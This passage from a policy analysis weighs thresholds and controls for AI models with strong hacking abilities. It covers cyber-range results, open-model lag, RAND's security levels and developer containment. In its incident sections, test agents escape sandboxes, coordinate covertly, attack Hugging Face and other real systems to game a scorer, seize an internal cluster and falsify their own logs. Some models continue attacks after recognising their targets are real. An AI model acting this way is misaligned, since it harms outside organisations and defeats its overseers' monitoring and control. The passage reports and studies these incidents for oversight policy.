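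OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September after it reached the Critical threshold, with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's system, crossing that threshold changes the conditions of release, but a stricter non-proliferation policy could use the same threshold to forbid release.

### AISI's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network with roughly 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model begins with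 access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers the second model to finish, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did so in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in AISI's later figures. AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment.

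Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model with a true success rate of 50% would finish three or fewer of its ten attempts about one time in six, and six or more over a third of the time. The improvement from 3 to 6 could therefore be partly luck. The change from no model finishing to several finishing is much stronger evidence of improvement, but it shows only that the models can take over a weakly defended network, because nobody was defending The Last Ones and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

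AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

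AISI's Zero Energy cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network split into corporate, management and research parts, with protected internal traffic and security software on the machines. The models received no passwords and had to recover the scrambled password of the research part's chief administrator account, which would give them control of that part. They tested their own theories about how the protections worked and wrote new tools when existing ones failed, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

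The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into an organisation is different from starting with a foothold inside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

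AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both warnings are reasonable, because the target was easier to attack than a well-run company, and the models might do better with more money, better tools or a human guiding them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the Zero Energy range may be the most useful result for anyone setting a threshold. OpenAI had rated that model High, and it never solved the range, while the first model rated Critical solved it every time. The boundary between the two levels matched a sharp difference in an independent test, even though its written definition looks vague. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one range and one company's models.

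### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9.

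The faster figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from the research organisation METR, which cover software tasks more broadly, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The tasks used for this measurement are becoming too easy for the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Zero Energy shows that progress continued after the spring, but it is a single test and gives no new doubling time. A law that defined a dangerous model by its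 score on a particular test would need a harder test within months.

### Hacking skill comes with coding skill

Hacking ability may be hard to restrict without also restricting other capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A programmer repairing a memory error and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand, for example, what the program does when someone sends it more data than it was written to handle. The attacker then writes code to trigger the error, runs it, works out why it failed and tries again, much as a programmer does in ordinary debugging.

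Developers can train a model to refuse to help with hacking, but the skill stays in the weights. They could also remove hacking material from the training data, although a model that understands software well could probably work out much of what was missing. In practice, a regulator has to restrict the whole model or control what each customer can do with it.

OpenAI took the second option with Astra. Ordinary customers got the model with its safeguards on, while a small group of testers got the advanced security functions. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI adds separate filters and monitors accounts.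 All these controls require the developer to keep control of the weights.

### A capability exists before its release

Controls on release do not prevent a model from being stolen beforehand or escaping during testing. In early August 2026, weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and the weights were already on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the growing risks to the July breach, in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and delayed larger runs for later versions until it had set stricter security requirements. It restarted its large frontier run on 28 August.

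Developers would also have to test repeatedly during training, because a single test at the end is not enough. AISI's higher scores for Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model, without any new product to alert outsiders. Developers would also need strong security in place before a model is likely to cross the threshold, because a test can only detect an ability the model already has.

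### What a misplaced threshold costs

A threshold set too low restricts models that would have done little harm. Defenders lose useful tools, and some customers move to developers with weaker safeguards. OpenAI admits that Astra's protections may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. Frequent false alarms would also make companies and voters less likely to take the next warning seriously.

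A threshold that is too high leaves a dangerous model unrestricted, and nobody can recall its weights once they are published or stolen. An overly strict restriction is easier to correct because the developer can loosen it later.

A simple calculation shows how this difference should affect the decision. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model goes unrestricted, and C the loss from restricting a harmless one. Restriction is worthwhile when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/(C + L). If L is twenty times C, restriction is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5 per cent, so "cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for strict safeguards. If L is only twice C, the required probability rises to 33 per cent.

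People who disagree about thresholds are often disagreeing about L and C. The calculation treats the harm from delay as fixed, although it can be much larger for a hospital that could have used the model to find a flaw before criminals did. The size of these losses depends on whether the models help attackers or defenders more.

### Whether hacking models favour attack or defence

In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, found that AI had so far helped attackers do familiar things only somewhat better. This finding supports sceptics of non-proliferation, because restrictions are hard to justify if attackers gain little from the technology.

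The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which broke into organisations or disrupted their services. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* links the rise to Artex and Cairn, two free programs that use AI to test networks for weaknesses. Attackers run such programs with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days.

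The January finding is still partly right. The attackers in the NCSC's cases used no new flaws. They looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried weak passwords, and AI let them do this quickly, persistently and cheaply. That fits the agency's annual report. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* says the report found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The methods changed little, but the number of attacks rose. The number matters more for a badly protected organisation, which may have survived mainly because nobody had got round to attacking it.

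Publicly known attacks are also weak evidence about the newest models, because criminals cannot get the most capable ones without safeguards. Zero Energy suggests what could happen if they could. Defenders should not be too reassured by the simple methods attackers use with today's cheap models.

Defenders have advantages too, because they have their own source code and network plans, which an attacker usually lacks, and can lawfully get access to the best models first. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* argues that AI can help them strengthen systems, detect intrusions and respond automatically, and that organisations which prepare now can keep an advantage. When AISI tried this on its own systems, every model it used found something worth fixing. One finding was a configuration mistake that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five separate steps, and AISI's engineers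 thought routine review would probably have missed it.

After finding a flaw, defenders still have to confirm that it is real, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and get every user to install it. An attacker needs only one working flaw in one machine that has not been updated. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and AI makes that comparison faster. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which is realistic for a bank's website but much less so for control equipment in a power station, where owners may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

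A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI suggests that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will go to whoever is better at what AI cannot yet do, such as niche technical work or recruiting an insider. Defenders might also eventually win because old software contains a limited number of flaws and AI can find nearly all of them. But programmers, and increasingly AI systems, keep writing new software, which adds new flaws.

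Supporters of non-proliferation need to show only that attackers benefit more than defenders until defenders have repaired their systems, not that attackers will always have the advantage. The evidence for this is fairly good, because copying a model takes much less time than replacing an old computer system. If defenders do win in the long run, that favours delaying the spread of a capability until the repairs are done over restricting it permanently.

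### How far behind the followers are

How long a restriction can delay access to a capability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. It concluded that the open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

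The range partly reflects different kinds of test. On short, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best hacking model even then. Open models seem to catch up on individual skills sooner than on long attacks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges.

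Price also matters, because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is weaker at hacking, for the price of one with Claude. A full 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the lag at about four months, and AISI has given a range of four to eight months based on outside data.

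AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested a third open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published the results in July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits. That margin doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag, because the comparison was with the best models of the day, and when the frontier is moving fast, a model only a few months behind can still score far lower.

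If the same lag applied to later models, open models as good as the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and open models as good as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* attributes to AISI the similar view that open-weight models might reach comparable hacking ability in 2027. These dates are rough, and AISI warned that its estimate cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

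The lag is also measured from the leader's release to the follower's. If the leader had a capability for three months before releasing it, a follower measured as five months behind released its equivalent eight months after the capability first existed. Those extra three months help defenders only if the developer gives them early access.

### Catching up with one hundredth of the compute

Developers of leading open models have a lot of compute, so a smaller actor would need longer to build the same capability independently. How much longer depends mainly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose an actor has one hundredth of the compute that today's frontier model required. If efficiency improves r-fold each year, the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of rᵗ after t years. The actor can match it when rᵗ reaches 100, so t = ln 100 / ln r.

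| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to reach today's frontier with 1/100 of the compute | Extra years if the actor has 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Epoch AI researchers published the three-fold estimate in 2024, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. Their later work, which put many different tests on one scale, found somewhat faster progress, closer to six-fold. The rates of 16 and 60 are the ends of a rough estimate by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on models from 2023 to 2025. His figures are higher partly because they include improvements made after the main stage of training and measure how quickly followers catch up. That makes them more relevant to proliferation, but they cover a short period and few models.

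The calculation assumes that the actor's compute stays the same, that the actor learns of every improvement in efficiency, and that those improvements work as well for small training runs as for large ones. It also assumes that the actor has the necessary data and engineers, and does not steal, download or distil anyone else's model. If the actor doubles its compute every year, a three-fold annual gain in efficiency has the same effect as a six-fold one, and the wait falls from 4.2 years to 2.6. Secrecy about methods would lengthen the wait. At the end of the wait, the actor will only have reached today's frontier, and the frontier will have advanced.

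The last column of the table shows that if tighter chip controls cut an actor's compute by a further nine-tenths, they would delay the actor by about two years at the slowest rate of efficiency gains, but by less than seven months at the fastest. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore matters as much to a planner as the number of chips smuggled.

The same formula helps to explain why leading open models lag so little. At a six-fold rate, a developer with half the leader's compute would be less than five months behind. For most small actors, the wait in the table doesn't matter as long as a richer developer publishes its weights, because in five months they can download a model that would take them years to build. A planner who expects open releases to continue should therefore expect a restriction to hold for months. Planning for one to four years makes sense only if the policy also prevents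 open release, theft and distillation.

### What defenders can do with the time

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos Preview, is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that the model soon found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

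Repairs initially lagged far behind discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, which was one reason it gave few details. Some developers fixed flaws quickly. Later that month, Mozilla said that a single new release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found. Mozilla has a paid security team, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Many other widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who may suddenly receive more reports than they can read.

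The value of a head start therefore depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws as well as how long the head start lasts. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. The share left after t months is 0.5^(t/3), which is about 40 per cent after four months and 20 per cent after seven. If they needed six months to fix half, about 63 per cent would remain after four months and 45 per cent after seven.

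Faster repair can achieve as much as a longer restriction. To cut the share of flaws still unfixed from 40 per cent to 20, a government could try to hold the capability back for seven months instead of four. It could also keep the restriction at four months and help defenders fix half the remaining flaws every seven weeks or so, instead of every three months. Paying for more maintainers may well be easier than delaying a foreign developer.

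The calculation is optimistic in some respects. It assumes that no new flaws appear and that the last flaws are as easy to fix as the first, although the last are likely to be in old equipment that its maker no longer supports. It also counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, although users may take months to install it. Software patches also don't fix weak passwords, which enabled many of the attacks in the autumn of 2026. The NCSC advises owners to take systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them properly.

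## Judging whether a developer can secure and contain a dangerous model

The months of delay that a restriction provides are lost as soon as someone copies the model or it escapes on its own. A government that relies on a developer's restraint therefore has to judge both the developer's security and its containment, which need different evidence. Security engineers have guarded valuable files for decades and broadly agree on the basics. Nearly all the evidence on containing models that can hack dates from 2026, and most of it is bad.

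### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest group each should stop. Many frontier laboratories now use the report as a standard, according to *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a Homeland Security News Wire interview with its lead author, Sella Nevo.

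| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, logs of every sensitive use, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
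| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, protection fit for top-secret material, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent encryption but a forgotten, unprotected copy of the weights is still at the lowest level. Insiders first appear in the table at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

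SL4's hardware limits on how fast data can leave a machine slow theft because model weights are large. Suppose a machine serves a thousand customers at once and sends each of them 100 tokens a second, or about 400 kilobytes of text a second in total. If the hardware caps output at that rate, a thief using the machine's whole capacity would need 29 days to copy a terabyte of weights. But a thief who controls thirty such machines can take a different part from each and finish in a day. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits, with some calling them extremely useful and nearly free and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Based on this arithmetic, the limits seem to help a lot if the thief controls only a few machines and somebody is watching, and very little otherwise.

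SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. The higher levels slow developers down more and make them less open. SL4 requires a developer to prioritise preventing leaks over its other goals, test the integrity of some employees and keep details of its defences secret. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. A laboratory run this way would also be harder for outsiders to inspect, which is a problem for a policy that depends on inspection.

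RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of its measures could take years and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state. Developers make their money by connecting models to the internet, so if RAND is right, a company that sells a dangerous model widely cannot also promise to keep it from the best foreign intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for data centres at this level, appeared in 2026, but its publication does not mean that developers are close to meeting them.

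A developer needs RAND's security level 3 (SL3) to stop terrorists and criminal gangs. It probably needs SL4 to stop North Korea, since an old estimate that RAND cites puts the country's cyber budget at $400 million to $800 million. The levels are informed opinion about what ought to work, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance regime. Its experts' views on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a great power. A developer that announces it has reached SL4 has therefore shown that it adopted certain protections, but not that they would stop an attacker.

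The five levels cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends them to algorithmic know-how, which is harder to secure because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

### What developers claim, and who has checked

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had started limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. It aimed to stop sophisticated criminals but did not claim to stop a state that specifically targeted it, which puts the claim near SL3. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos had become worth stealing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing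 clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

OpenAI announced tighter control of access to weights in August, after its July breach. Neither company's account is an outside finding that its weights are safe from a given class of attacker. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers probed the company's safeguards. Those tests help an assessor judge how easily a customer can misuse a model, but they are much less informative about whether a thief can copy it.

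A developer can sincerely claim to have a protection that isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months. An assessor using a checklist would have given Anthropic credit for having the filters. An assessor needs to see a protection working everywhere the model runs.

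Public evidence about Chinese developers is thinner still. Several of them publish the weights of their leading models, and RAND notes that there is no point in guarding particular copies of a model anyone can download. For models kept private, RAND's analysis assumes a foreign thief working in secret. RAND expects any company to have a significantly harder time if its own country's intelligence services use state power against it. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese company could probably not refuse its own government a copy of a model. But that is little evidence of whether the company could keep the model from a criminal gang. An assessor should record the answer as unknown, not as a failure.

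The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that a developer's models are secure. RAND found that most advanced state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. It also found that the weights of one leading model, arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) a program to break into and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access.

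Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both independent research groups, reconstructed what happened next (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents discovered an unauthorised way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

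The agents' motive was to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the text.

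The agents did limited damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

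OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software service they were using to communicate. It repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July.
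- On 8 July agents were back on the internet.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and 54 days after agents first reached the internet. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

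OpenAI paused some training, locked away the research model's weights, and built stricter sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement-learning runs that involve tool use, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alarms, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

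Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They published a good deal that embarrassed the company, so a reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went too far in objecting that work under such terms is not independent in any sense. The narrow scope is a bigger problem for an assessor. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Assessors therefore have only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings of May and June, which reveal most about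 how the company is run.

### Anthropic's three breaches and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models were working on exercises set up with Irregular, the outside testing company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

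In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then took and used the company's credentials. An unreleased model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into one.

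The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest model, which is unreleased, worked out that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The earliest of the three dates from April, and Anthropic found them all on 24 July, a day after it began looking. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint is fair,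 although Anthropic deserves credit for searching when nobody had accused it of anything.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations and wrote rules for those organisations. Before each test, testers should verify that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should monitor runs as they happen. They should also tell the model what it must not do. If they only tell it that it has no internet access and that turns out to be false, the model may draw the wrong conclusion.

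AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August. Mythos 5, running without its hacking safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so no barrier failed, but the model went beyond its task, which is also a failure of containment. An assessor has to hold a dangerous model to test it, so the assessor's own precautions need checking as well. Google and Meta have also had escapes, so the problem is not limited to one or two careless companies.

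### Negligence or a problem that grows with capability

Many security professionals see these incidents as a familiar failure to take precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for practitioners, points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The evidence for this reading is strong. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which nobody had checked properly. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing in The Korea Times, likewise sees human error amplified by AI, and compares the breach to the suspected but unproven escape of Covid-19 from a laboratory.

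Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment, meaning that the models themselves were disposed to act against their developers' intentions. They expect such failures to become more dangerous as models improve. The July agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running agent of similar ability could have reached alone. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification. All of it was small in scale, and the agents that gave a reason were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but monitors and assessors rely on the same records.

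Anthropic's account of its training supports a version of this worry. Models learn by earning rewards on practice tasks, and some learn reward hacking, collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as faulty. Its researchers later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking gets harder to monitor and reduce as models advance.

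Other evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three to stop. Three cases prove little, as Anthropic says, but they do not fit a simple rule that more capable models behave worse.

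OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the negligence reading, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so they may do worse at detecting the next escape.

An essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes alignment, which changes the model, from control, which puts safeguards around it. It argues that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was at fault, and that the law should make companies liable for what their agents do. But it says control is not a solved problem, and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn the results into usable tools and reorganise so that staff use them. The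 essay is "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, partly because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

The same essay concedes that its writers had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters for their optimism, because the available controls only protect people if companies use them. The middle position still fits the evidence better than the other two. Ordinary negligence explains why the July attack got as far as it did, but not why hundreds of agents attempted it.

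If negligence is the main cause of escapes, inspections and liability could bring several developers up to standard within months. If containment gets harder as models become more capable, a developer that contains this year's model may fail with next year's, and at some point no holder may be safe, as supporters of a universal ban already believe. The test is whether serious escapes continue at companies that have put the known precautions in place.

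### What "trusted" should mean

Strategists who talk about keeping dangerous models with trusted developers usually mean companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Both failed the containment half of the test in 2026. After these failures, nobody should assume that the 5 per cent figure in the earlier illustration applies to them. But none of the failures caused a catastrophe, so they don't show that either company belongs with the careless holder at 30 per cent.

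A good reputation is also too general to be useful. Anthropic's models reached real companies from a partner's test environment, not from Anthropic's own training systems. That partner, Irregular, was experienced; its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions. OpenAI's early July repairs failed within about a day of testing resuming. "Trusted" should therefore mean that a developer has shown a stated level of security and containment for a particular model, in every place where it runs, on a particular date. A new version, testing partner or internet connection would require a new judgement.

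The two halves of the test also overlap. RAND advised anyone building for SL3 to assume that an attacker may be an insider, know of secret flaws, or have studied the system longer than its designers. The July agents, with administrator control of an OpenAI cluster, came close to fitting all three descriptions. A security review that covers only human thieves would miss them. Detection time also matters for theft. In the earlier example, a thief needed 29 days to copy the weights through one machine. A company that noticed within 11 days, the time between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's alarm, could stop the copying, but by three months the thief would have finished.

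Whoever does the judging will find that little is visible without the developer's cooperation, apart from what victims publish and how released models behave. Even an inspector on site depends on the developer's records, and should have the right to choose which weeks to examine. The main requests, and how far an outsider could verify the answers, would be these:

| What to ask for | What an outsider can verify |
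|---|---|
| A list of every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach them | That the listed copies exist and who has access. Nobody can prove that there are no others. |
| Results of attempts to steal the weights, including by people posing as staff | An independent team can repeat the attempts. A failed theft proves less than a successful one. |
| The highest speed at which data can leave each machine that holds the weights | An inspector can measure this on site, most reliably where hardware sets the limit. |
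| Results of the model's own supervised attempts to leave its sandbox | Testers with the same model and sandbox can repeat them. A pass covers only that version and setup. |
| Records of recent alarms, with the first warning, the time to a halt and who decided | Victims and suppliers have their own dates. An unannounced drill can test the response. |
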